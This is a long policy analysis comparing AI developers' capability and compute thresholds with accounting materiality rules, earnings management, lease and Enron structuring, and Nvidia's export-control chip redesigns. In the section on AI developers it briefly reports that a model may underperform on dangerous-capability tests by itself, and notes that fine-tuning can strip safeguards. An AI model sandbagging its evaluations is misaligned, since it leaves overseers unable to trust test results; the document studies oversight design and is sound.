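Google DeepMind already compares new versions with the last fully assessed one. Anthropic did the same under its 2024 rule, which was triggered by either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements. Effective compute converts an improvement in performance into the extra training compute that would have produced it, so it includes the effect of better algorithms.

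If the table shows effective compute, the sixth release would have triggered a full assessment. If the developer released a model every two months, the six-month limit would have applied sooner, at the third release.

Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure those later improvements. As a result, a model could have 3.5 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, plus five months of later improvements worth another doubling, and meet neither condition despite a combined sevenfold gain. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment, but that depended on one person's judgment.

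Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

The weakness is that the policy counts system cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, as public analyses. If Anthropic published a risk analysis in a system card for each of the six releases, each analysis would become the baseline for the next. The company would then compare every model with one that was only 1.3 times weaker, as in the rollover method. This is an inference from the policy's wording, which Anthropic may interpret more strictly.

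The consequences are limited, because the next Risk Report is never more than six months away and the system cards would contain some analysis. But Anthropic aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards, so a model could be several steps beyond the last one that got a thorough review.

The same policy has a better baseline. To decide which internal models a Risk Report must cover, Anthropic compares their risks with those of models in an earlier Risk Report, and system cards do not count. Using that baseline for the extra analyses too would solve the problem.

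The European Code comes close to the iron curtain method. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe its original justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use could each be a reason. Because the signatory has to check the original justification, small changes made since that justification should count together. For its most capable models, the signatory must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

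A developer that switches to a cumulative comparison may find that some of its models are overdue for assessment. The SEC staff's transition rule suggests that a regulator could give developers one chance to catch up without penalty, if they list each change they had previously treated as minor.

### Compute added after the main training run

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold must decide whether later training counts towards the total. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

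A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold of 10^26. If its developer then fine-tunes it three times, using 4 × 10^24 operations each time, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^26. Each round adds less than 5% to the original compute, but the third takes the model over the threshold.

The law is less strict about cumulative changes to a model that is already covered. The developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version, but a large developer decides for itself what that means. It could compare each version only with the previous one, in which case a series of small changes might never require a new report. But it must describe its method in its published framework, so outsiders can check for this weakness.

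The law is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the law appears to count the original developer's compute too. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used.

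But if the law left out the original compute, a company could fine-tune a powerful open model, sell access to it and face little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but applying the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. He also suggests that the state may need to also count a larger model's compute when a developer trains a small model to imitate it.

The EU treats the original developer and other companies differently. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts is part of that model's life. The developer therefore cannot restart the count by calling an update a new model.

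A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

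The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would reach a third at first. A company whose modification does reach a third has duties only for that modification.

Read literally, the one-third test applies to one modification at a time. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. Together they would add 90%, but none would take on a developer's duties. Since the test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the last company had changed the model significantly.

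A small amount of training can have a large effect, so adding up the compute more carefully would not solve every problem. Anthropic's 2025 policy noted that fine-tuning would probably make it easy to remove a model's safeguards. A company that removed them might use far less than a third of the original compute and still make the model much more dangerous.

### Harm that comes in small pieces

A model can also give modest help at many points in an attack. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 0.6^5, or about 8%. The help at any one step looks minor, but the novice is now about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

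A developer that tests each of the five steps separately could conclude each time that the help is not significant, even if the combined help is. It needs at least some tests of the whole sequence. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is better in this respect because it covers the entire process, from designing the agent to releasing it.

Several models working together raise the same issue. One might plan an attack, another write the code and a third check it for mistakes. Testing each model alone would underestimate what the three can do together. The European Code tells signatories to consider any software that they can reasonably foresee a model becoming part of. California excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If each of the three models contributed only a little, each developer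 could argue that the exclusion applied.

California's definition of catastrophic risk limits aggregation further. It covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". Suppose criminals use a model in 500 separate attacks on small hospitals, each causing $4 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the $1 billion threshold.

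The law doesn't define "incident" on its own, so a court might treat one group's campaign as a single incident. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents explicitly includes a series of related events. But if 500 unconnected criminals had each used the same model, it would be hard to call their attacks one incident under either the law or the SEC's rule.

The limit is justified because, without it, losses from ordinary fraud committed with a widely used model could add up to more than $1 billion, and the developer would have to treat common crime as a catastrophe. A regulator could keep the limit for the heaviest duties and still collect figures on smaller harms.

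California will do this only to a small extent. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include any death or injury caused by the loss of control of a frontier model, but not the 500 hospital attacks.

The risks from different developers add up as well. If ten developers each accept a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe that year is about one in 100. To keep the total at one in 1,000, each would have to stay below about one in 10,000. An auditor can add up all the known errors in one company's accounts, but no one has comparable information about every developer's risks.

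California's definition helps with this. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the public source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

### The auditor's margin

Adding up known errors is not enough, because auditors will miss some. They therefore work to a lower limit, called performance materiality, which they commonly set at 50% to 75% of the overall limit. They set it lower for a company whose past accounts contained many errors.

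For the manufacturer with an overall limit of $2 million, the auditor might set performance materiality at 60%, or $1.2 million. It would then plan more extensive tests than it would for a limit of $2 million. If it found errors of $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, and management declined to correct any of them, each would be well below both limits. But together they would total $900,000, leaving only $1.1 million of the overall limit for errors the auditor had not found.

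The auditor can see this from its running list of uncorrected errors. Without the list, management could persuade the auditor to dismiss three errors, one at a time, because each is small. The list is also useful the following year, since an uncorrected error may still be on the balance sheet.

A similar list would help an AI developer, although this is another inference. It could include improvements since the last full assessment, tests that did not go as planned, known ways around the safeguards, and new tools available to the model. Even if staff had good reasons to accept each item, someone should periodically check whether the model would still pass when all the items are considered together.

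Anthropic's current policy partly accounts for how small changes add up. Each Risk Report must describe changes in the company's safeguards since the last report and explain how they affect overall risk, but the company only has to include "noteworthy" changes. Auditors, by contrast, list every error that is not clearly trivial, because they cannot know in advance which small errors will matter in combination.

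### How large a safety buffer needs to be

In AI, the equivalent of performance materiality is a safety buffer, the distance between the level that sets off a response and the level that is dangerous. Two things can use it up. Models improve between assessments, and tests may underestimate what a model can already do. As a rough guide:

buffer needed = growth before the next full assessment × factor by which tests underestimate ability

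Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which was meant to ensure that tests would trigger an alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If the effective compute of a model just under the alarm threshold grew fourfold before its next assessment, it would reach two-thirds of the dangerous level (4 ÷ 6). That would leave a factor of 1.5 for everything the tests had missed. Two unnoticed improvements of 1.3 times each would exceed that margin, since 1.3 × 1.3 is about 1.7.

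Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have the same purpose but are tied to the date of the next full assessment, so the size of the buffer depends on how quickly the company expects its models to improve. This is sensible because faster progress calls for a larger buffer, but it relies on the company's forecast. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, the alert will come too late.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold figure and instead required informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's test results. It still described a precise buffer as an "aspirational goal", but said the science of testing could not yet support one.

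A buffer that is too small gives false reassurance, and one that is too large means every new model crosses the trigger threshold. Compute is also an awkward unit for the buffer, because a model's abilities may improve gradually with added compute for a long time and then jump.

Auditors cannot calculate the errors they have missed either, and the range of 50% to 75% is a convention based on experience. They set a margin anyway, because without one they would be assuming that they had found everything. Their advantage is that later audits often reveal what earlier ones missed. AI developers have had much less time to learn from their mistakes, which is a reason for them to set a larger margin until they have more experience.

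The European Code similarly requires a safety margin but gives no number. In setting the margin, signatories must consider possible improvements after the assessment, weaknesses in the tests, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. They must then give details of the margin in their report to the EU's AI Office. The Office can question a margin that looks too small, which is harder when a policy says only that a model must be "sufficiently" far from a threshold.

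Developers can also use past errors to estimate how large the buffer should be. They could retest an old model a year later, using the best methods then available. If it performs 1.8 times as well as it did in the original assessment, the first tests underestimated it by that factor. They could then compare each forecast of progress with actual progress. If actual progress has been as much as 1.5 times the forecast, the next buffer should allow for at least that much error.

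Assessing models more often reduces the buffer they need. Suppose tests underestimate ability by a factor of 1.5 and each release is 1.3 times as capable as the last:

| Full assessment after every | Growth between assessments | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 releases | 4.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 3 releases | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 releases | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |

Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve their methods, and poor tests mean the buffer has to be larger again. A developer could avoid some of this problem by assessing a model more often only when it gets close to a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for something like this. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

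When the estimates are very uncertain, the developer can use a range. If capabilities could grow three to five times before the next assessment, and test results could be too low by a factor of 1.2 to 2, the buffer should be a factor of between 3.6 and 10. A model within a factor of 10 of the dangerous level could trigger extra tests, which are relatively cheap, and one within a factor of 3.6 could trigger the safeguards.

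## Preventing developers from arranging things to stay just below the line

A safety buffer allows for honest mistakes but offers less protection against structuring, the practice of arranging transactions or products so that each stays just under a limit. A developer that knows exactly where a trigger threshold is can plan around it, as companies have long done with accounting limits.

### Too few small losses

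If companies never adjusted their results, small losses would be about as common as small profits. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found far fewer small losses and far more small profits than expected among American companies. They also found unusually few small decreases in earnings and unusually many small increases.

They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to show a profit instead. For companies heading for a small fall in earnings, the estimate was 8% to 12%. Managing earnings can mean making false entries, but it also includes legal choices such as postponing an advertising campaign.

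Researchers call this kind of pile-up on the favourable side of a limit bunching. To test for it, a researcher would:

1. Sort the results into narrow bands, for example half a percentage point of return on assets.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from zero, where companies have little reason to adjust anything.
3. Extend the curve across zero to estimate how many companies each band would have held without any adjustment.
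4. Check that the number missing below zero roughly equals the surplus above it, since a company that crosses zero leaves one side and joins the other.

These invented figures show what the researcher looks for:

| Return on assets | Companies expected | Companies observed |
|---|---|---|
| −1% to −0.5% | 230 | 205 |
| −0.5% to 0 | 250 | 150 |
| 0 to 0.5% | 270 | 370 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 280 | 305 |

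Here, 125 fewer companies than expected are below zero and 125 more than expected are above it. About 26% of the 480 companies expected to report a small loss seem to have moved above zero.

In *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022) ran a test of this kind on American listed companies from 1992 to 2018 and estimated that about 15% of yearly results had shifted from loss to profit. Some managers might have worked harder when a profit was within reach, so the researchers repeated the test using cash flow, which is harder to change through accounting. The figure fell to about 4%, which suggests that accounting choices caused most of the shift.

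Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 that researchers' own methods had created the gap. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide earnings by share price or market value. Investors tend to value loss-making companies differently, so the division can push small losses away from zero. Leaving out companies with incomplete data could also remove more small losses than small profits. When Durtschi and Easton changed these choices, the gap disappeared.

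Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the new methods had hidden a real gap. A large company can shift its earnings by more than a small one, partly because its auditor's materiality threshold is higher. A band $1 million wide is therefore far too wide for a company worth $7.5 million and far too narrow for one worth $2 billion. When they adjusted the bands for company size, they found a statistically significant gap in every size quartile except the one with the smallest companies, where the evidence was inconclusive.

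They also cited Gilliam and colleagues (2013), who found that the gap at zero disappeared after Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002. The statistical methods had not changed, so they are unlikely to have produced the earlier gap. Jorgensen, Lee and Rock also rejected the statistical explanation in *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* (2014), using earnings per share as companies reported them.

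The gap is probably real, but its cause is less certain. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) looked at accruals, which are entries for money a company has earned or owes but not yet received or paid. They found unusually high levels of discretionary accruals both in companies with small profits and in companies with small losses. If managers were using accruals to escape small losses, the companies with small profits should have had more. Dechow and colleagues listed several innocent explanations for the gap, including stock exchanges' preference for listing profitable companies.

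They also found that the gap at zero had shrunk over time while the gap around analysts' forecasts had grown. Managers may have shifted their efforts to the target investors had come to care about most.

### Rounding up to the next cent

Companies usually report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so 22.4 cents becomes 22 and 22.5 becomes 23. A manager whose company earned 22.4 cents per share therefore needs only another tenth of a cent to report a full extra cent. If the company has 100 million shares, that takes $100,000, which is less than half of 1% of its $22.4 million profit. An auditor using the 5% rule would have no reason to object.

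Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022) found in *Quadrophobia* that the digit 4 appears in the tenths place of quarterly results less often than expected. An early version of their study covered nearly 489,000 quarterly results from 1980 to 2006, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up*. Fours made up 8.5% of the tenths digits instead of the expected 10%, a shortfall of about 7,300.

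Malenko and colleagues scored each company on how strongly its own history showed the pattern. A high score predicted later restatements, SEC enforcement and shareholder lawsuits. Fours were especially rare when rounding up would let the company meet analysts' forecasts, and investors did not seem to detect the rounding.

According to AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number*, the computer maker Dell never reported quarterly earnings per share with a 4 in the tenths-of-a-cent place between its stock market debut in 1988 and 2006. In 2007 it restated several years of accounts, and in 2010 it settled SEC charges that it had used hidden reserves to manipulate its quarterly results. If each digit were equally likely, a company would have about a one in 1,600 chance of going 70 quarters without a 4, but among several thousand companies with equally long histories, a few would do so by luck.

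In 2018 the SEC sent questions to at least ten companies about adjustments that might have raised their earnings per share. It used data analysis to find suspicious patterns, and several cases followed:

- Interface, a carpet maker, agreed to pay $5 million in 2020. SEC (2020) found that it had often made unsupported adjustments when its own forecasts indicated that it would miss analysts' estimates.
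- Fulton Financial agreed to pay $1.5 million the same year. It had held back an allowance in good quarters, then reversed it to gain a cent in a quarter that would otherwise have fallen short.
- Rollins, a pest control company, agreed to pay $8 million. It had cut its reserves by enough to round earnings up to the next cent, according to the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022).
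- Gentex had to pay $4 million after reducing the amount it set aside for bonuses. Without that change it would have missed the forecast by one cent, as Cooley PubCo (2023) reported.

Interface, Fulton and Rollins settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC still had to find the entries behind each result, because an odd pattern of digits does not prove that anyone broke a rule.

### Leases just under 90%, and Enron's 3%

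A company that rents a machine for most of its useful life has in effect bought it on credit. American rules issued in 1976 therefore required a company to record a lease as debt if it met any of four conditions. One was that the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life. Another was that the present value of the minimum payments was at least 90% of the asset's value.

Under the 90% test, a lease on a $10 million aircraft went on the balance sheet if the payments were worth $9 million, but all of it could stay off if they were worth $8.9 million. Companies and their advisers wrote leases to stay below 90%. They could, for instance, replace some of the fixed rent with rent that depended on sales, which the test did not count.

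In 2005 the SEC's staff estimated that American listed companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future lease payments that were not on their balance sheets. Much of that came from ordinary rentals, so the figure measures the debt the rule left out rather than the extent of structuring.

The standard that listed companies adopted in 2019 requires them to put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet. They must still classify leases to decide how to spread the cost, but the standard now uses the phrases "major part" and "substantially all" instead of fixed percentages. The accompanying guidance accepts 75% and 90% as a reasonable way to apply those phrases. Many companies still use these percentages, but staying below them no longer keeps the debt off the balance sheet.

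The new standard has a bright line of its own at 12 months. To stop companies from disguising a long lease as a series of short ones, it requires them to count any renewal they are reasonably certain to make.

Enron took advantage of accounting guidance that let a company leave a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. In 1997 Enron used an entity called Chewco to buy a pension fund's share of a partnership for $383 million, so Chewco needed about $11.5 million in outside equity to stay out of Enron's accounts.

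Nearly all of that came from Barclays, through loans that the parties described as equity. Chewco's backers also set aside $6.6 million in cash as security for the bank. This left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3% of the price, so the deal failed the test that Enron had designed it to pass. In 2001, Enron included Chewco and the partnership in its accounts, which cut its 1999 profit by $153 million and added $685 million to its debt for that year.

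In 2003 the FASB replaced the 3% rule with a test of who bears an entity's risks. Under the new test, the company that expected to absorb most of an entity's losses, or receive most of its gains, had to include the entity in its financial statements. The FASB also presumed that outside equity below 10% was too little for an entity to finance itself without other support, unless the company could show otherwise. Equity above 10% was not automatically enough. A 2009 revision put more weight on who controls the entity's main activities, but it kept the 10% presumption.

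The lease standard removed most of the reward for staying below the old threshold, while the Enron reform made the numerical threshold less decisive. An AI regulator could take either approach. For example, if models just below a compute threshold had nearly the same reporting duties as models just above it, a developer would gain little by cutting its training run short.

### What the law does about deliberate small amounts

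Under the SEC staff's 1999 bulletin, intent can be strong evidence that a small error is material, though it does not make the error material by itself. A manager who deliberately overstates profit by 4% presumably believes that investors will care about a 4% difference. The staff also thought investors would want to know if managers were manipulating profits by amounts just below a percentage threshold.

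Companies have a separate duty to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", which applies even to immaterial errors. Whether a company has breached it depends partly on how the error arose, how much it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rule was. Minor slips in routine bookkeeping usually don't breach it. But the staff thought it unlikely that a company could ever reasonably leave an error uncorrected as part of senior managers' efforts to manage earnings.

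This duty helps the SEC because the agency does not have to prove that investors would have cared. The Fulton case, for example, rested on reporting, record-keeping and internal controls, not fraud.

A similar duty would suit AI testing, although no source proposes it on this basis. It could require a developer to keep accurate records of every test of a dangerous ability, including tests it discarded. A reviewer could then object to a missing result without proving that it would have changed the final decision.

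The law on cash deposits goes further and makes structuring itself a crime. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been illegal to split up a transaction to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a debt. After learning the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each.

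The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only "willful" violations, which the majority held required prosecutors to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. Prosecutors must still prove that a person meant to avoid the report, but not that the person knew structuring was illegal.

The stricter law also caught people whose money was legal. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses because of their deposit patterns, and a Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that most of the money in the cases it reviewed had come from legal sources. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the person was hiding another crime.

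Merger law takes a milder approach. Companies must notify the government before completing deals above a certain size ($126.4 million in 2025). If they structure a deal to avoid this duty, officials disregard the structure and look at the substance of the deal. A buyer that splits a $200 million purchase into two $100 million purchases to avoid filing still has to file. Companies can be fined for failing to file, but splitting the deal is not a separate crime.

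For AI, it is usually better to start by disregarding the arrangement than by punishing the developer. If a developer splits one training project between two subsidiaries, the regulator mainly needs the developer to meet the duties that would have applied to the whole project. Punishment makes more sense when the developer has also lied about what it did.

### Chips designed to fit export limits

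The best-documented case of structuring in AI involves a chip supplier, not a model developer. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

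Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could escape the rule by reducing either one:

| Chip for China | How Nvidia fitted the limit | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | Lowered the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | Dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 |
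| H800 | Lowered the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | Dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 |
| H20 | Kept the processing score to 2,368, under a new limit of 2,400 | Required a licence in April 2025 |

The A800 and H800 kept nearly all of the original chips' processing performance for AI work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

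The October 2023 rule set its lower limit at a processing score of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 3.2. The H20 scored below 2,400, and the 1,600 limit did not apply because its density was about 2.9. Its processing score was only about 15% of the H100's, but its memory was about a fifth faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory.

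Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off, she would put export controls on the new chip the next day. But the government took more than a year to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, with a new licence requirement that covered memory and link speeds. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and orders it had already placed. The government agreed to let H20 sales resume that summer.

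These chips show how quickly a capable company can redesign a product around a published number when billions of dollars depend on it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect. The case does not show dishonesty, because Nvidia designed the chips openly and selling them was legal when it launched them.

California's compute and revenue thresholds have the same weakness as the 2022 rule, because a developer can avoid the heaviest duties by staying under either one.

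### What is known about AI developers

There is much less evidence that developers plan their models around legal or voluntary thresholds. No company is known to have shortened a training run to stay under a compute limit. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold. A company trying to avoid that threshold could have gone much closer to it, and DeepSeek's limited supply of chips is a simpler explanation for why it stayed below.

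Outsiders could not easily detect a developer arranging to stay just below the line. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, and an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more. That is too imprecise to distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

There are also few models to study. Suppose ten models fall close to a threshold and, without structuring, each would be equally likely to fall above or below it. Eight or more would then fall below it by chance about one time in 18. With forty models, 32 or more would fall below it by chance only about one time in 11,000.

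There is more evidence about release labels. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and did not publish its model card, the document describing its testing, until several weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments, which the company denied. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

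Each company's definition of a release or a frontier model affected what it published and when. But neither case shows that the company chose the label to avoid a duty. Preview releases are common in the software industry, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model.

A company can also narrow the duty that a threshold triggers. Eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it revised the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access. The timing looks bad because the company had an interest in being able to meet the standard. However, Anthropic published the change, and a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time might discover that part of it is unrealistic.

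Weak testing is even harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. Testers with less time are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, but competition is enough to explain the hurry. A model may also underperform on tests by itself, without any dishonesty from its developer.

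Developers have tuned models to score high on tests. In April 2025, Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with a specially adapted version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. On dangerous-capability tests, developers would have reason to want a low score instead. Meta's example does not show that anyone has cheated on those tests, but testers should confirm that they are testing the model the company plans to release.

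So far, structuring by AI developers is mostly suspected rather than proven. The incentive to do it is strongest where crossing a threshold would mean a halt.

### What each remedy would cost

A purpose-based clause is the broadest remedy. A law could provide that a duty still applies if a developer splits, shortens or relabels a project to avoid it. This would cover tricks lawmakers had not thought of, whereas the US government had to rewrite its chip limits after each new product.

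Purpose is hard to prove. If a training run stops at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the developer may have wanted to avoid the 10^26 threshold, or it may have run out of money or useful data. The regulator would need internal plans and messages to tell which. Honest developers near the line would have to document their reasons or accept duties they did not strictly owe. If officials inferred guilt from a pattern alone, they could punish innocent developers, as happened with the seizures from small businesses.

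A regulator can reduce that uncertainty by answering questions in advance, as American merger officials do for companies unsure whether they must file. It can also avoid having to judge a developer's purpose. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold because of the model's capabilities or impact, regardless of why the developer used less compute. This approach is easier to justify to an honest developer, but it leaves every developer below the threshold slightly unsure whether its model will be designated.

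California's law has no general anti-avoidance clause. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. That prohibition would cover a developer that lied about its training compute, but probably not one that openly stopped just short of the threshold.

Using several overlapping measures makes structuring more difficult, provided that exceeding any one of them is enough to trigger the policy. A developer might easily reduce its training compute but find it much harder to also keep the model's test scores, number of users and computing budget low. The measures have to include whatever makes the product valuable, however. The H20 chip stayed under two limits at once because neither covered memory speed.

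More measures also mean more false alarms. If three independent measures each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, together they flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³). These extra false alarms matter most when a flag triggers a halt.

Graduated duties reduce the reward for staying below any particular line. Suppose crossing a compute threshold adds $50 million in costs, and cutting a training run by 10% to stay below it would reduce the model's value by $10 million. The developer would gain a net $40 million by cutting. If the same costs were split equally across ten thresholds, spaced far enough apart that the cut avoided only one, the developer would save $5 million in costs but lose $10 million in model value, for a net loss of $5 million.

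This works well for duties that a regulator can divide, such as how often to report or how many outside tests to arrange. It works less well for securing a model's weights, because partial protection may still leave them open to theft, or for halting a training run, which a developer cannot do in part. Each additional step also needs its own definition, which companies and regulators may dispute.

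Keeping test details secret makes capability thresholds harder to game, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen. Volkswagen knew the conditions of official emissions tests in advance and used that knowledge to cheat. Its software detected the tests and turned on the full pollution controls, but on the road some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Auditors similarly have to include some unpredictable checks, so that managers cannot be sure which entries the auditors will examine.

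Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare properly or challenge a mistaken result. Testers could reduce this unfairness by publishing the threshold, the skills they test and some old questions. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the questions. The testers would need a separate system or strict limits on what the developer can record, as well as a steady supply of new questions.

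Checking whether models cluster just below the threshold takes comparatively few resources and places little burden on honest developers. A regulator would need compute figures for models well below the threshold as well as above it. California, for example, has a threshold of 10^26 operations but could collect confidential figures from 3 × 10^25 upwards. Developers that currently report nothing would have to submit a short return, and the regulator would have to protect commercially sensitive information.

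With so few models, an industry-wide pattern might take years to show up in the figures, but a single developer's history could be useful sooner. If its models repeatedly land just under a threshold, or it often redefines a category shortly before a release, a reviewer could ask for the internal planning documents. The SEC similarly used its earnings data to decide which companies to question.

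## Deciding who makes the call, when, and how the threshold may be changed

If a developer's own executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they can reach a favourable answer without redesigning anything. Companies face the same conflict of interest when they judge their own accounting errors. American law lets them make the first decision but gives several other people a chance to check it.

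### Who checks an accounting error

Suppose finance staff discover that their company overstated last year's profit by 4%. Managers write an analysis of whether the error is material, usually working through the nine factors in the SEC staff's 1999 bulletin. The auditor reads it and forms a separate view. The audit committee, made up of directors who are not managers, hears from both. The SEC's staff may later question what the company published, and shareholders may sue.

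| Who | What they can see | What they have reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Everything, including how the error arose and whose bonus it affected | Call the error small, to protect their pay and reputation |
| Auditor | The managers' analysis, the accounting records and its own list of errors | Keep a paying client and defend accounts it approved, but also avoid lawsuits and criticism from inspectors |
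| Audit committee | What the managers and the auditor bring to it | Avoid blame, with little time to investigate |
| SEC staff | Published filings and the company's replies to questions | Protect investors, with too few people to question most companies |
| Shareholders' lawyers | Internal emails and documents, if the case gets far enough | Call the error large, because they usually earn a share of any settlement |

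Nobody in the table is both fully informed and neutral when the company decides. The managers know the most and have the strongest reason to call the error small. The shareholders' lawyers have an incentive to call it large, but they usually cannot demand documents until a judge refuses to dismiss the case.

The written analysis makes the later checks possible. Managers write it knowing that an auditor will read it within weeks and that a court may compare it with their emails years later. Since 2002, a listed company's audit committee has had to hire the auditor and set its fee, which gives the auditor less reason to please the managers.

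The SEC's staff are a weaker check because they can ask only about errors a company has disclosed, and they rarely pursued the matter in the letters Acito and colleagues studied.

### Restatements and executives' pay

If a company concludes that its published accounts were materially wrong, it must tell investors within four business days to stop relying on them, and then reissue the accounts. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement.

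A company uses a "little r" restatement when an error was immaterial in each earlier year but correcting it all at once would distort the current year's figures, as with the liability that grew by $20 a year. The company revises the old figures the next time it publishes them, without issuing a warning.

Executives have reason to prefer the quieter "little r" restatements. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said in March 2022 that these had grown from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Better accounting may explain some of this, since the total number of restatements had also fallen. But Munter warned companies not to let the consequences of a restatement, such as lost pay or a lawsuit, bias their judgment of whether an error is material.

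That October, the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to recover executives' excess bonuses after either kind of restatement. The company recalculates bonuses for the previous three years using the corrected figures. Suppose a chief executive earned a $1 million bonus because profit reached $50 million, but the correct figure was $48 million. The chief executive must repay the whole bonus, even if they didn't know about the error.

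The rule removes one reason to choose a little r restatement over a Big R. But if managers conclude that the error is too small for either, the company can correct it in the current year's accounts and the executives keep their bonuses. The managers who would have to repay still write the first analysis, so they still have some reason to place an error below the lower threshold, where no restatement is needed. Companies must at least tick a box on the front of the annual report when the accounts correct an earlier error, and another if the correction required them to check executives' pay.

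Pay recovery could apply to AI, though this is an inference. A developer could agree to take back executives' bonuses if a later test showed that it had released a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. Someone outside the company would have to run that test, because executives who could lose their bonuses would have little reason to order it.

### A deadline that starts when the company decides

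A company can benefit as much from delaying a decision as from getting it wrong. The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents addresses this with two deadlines, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) explains. A company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, and must disclose a material incident within four business days of that decision.

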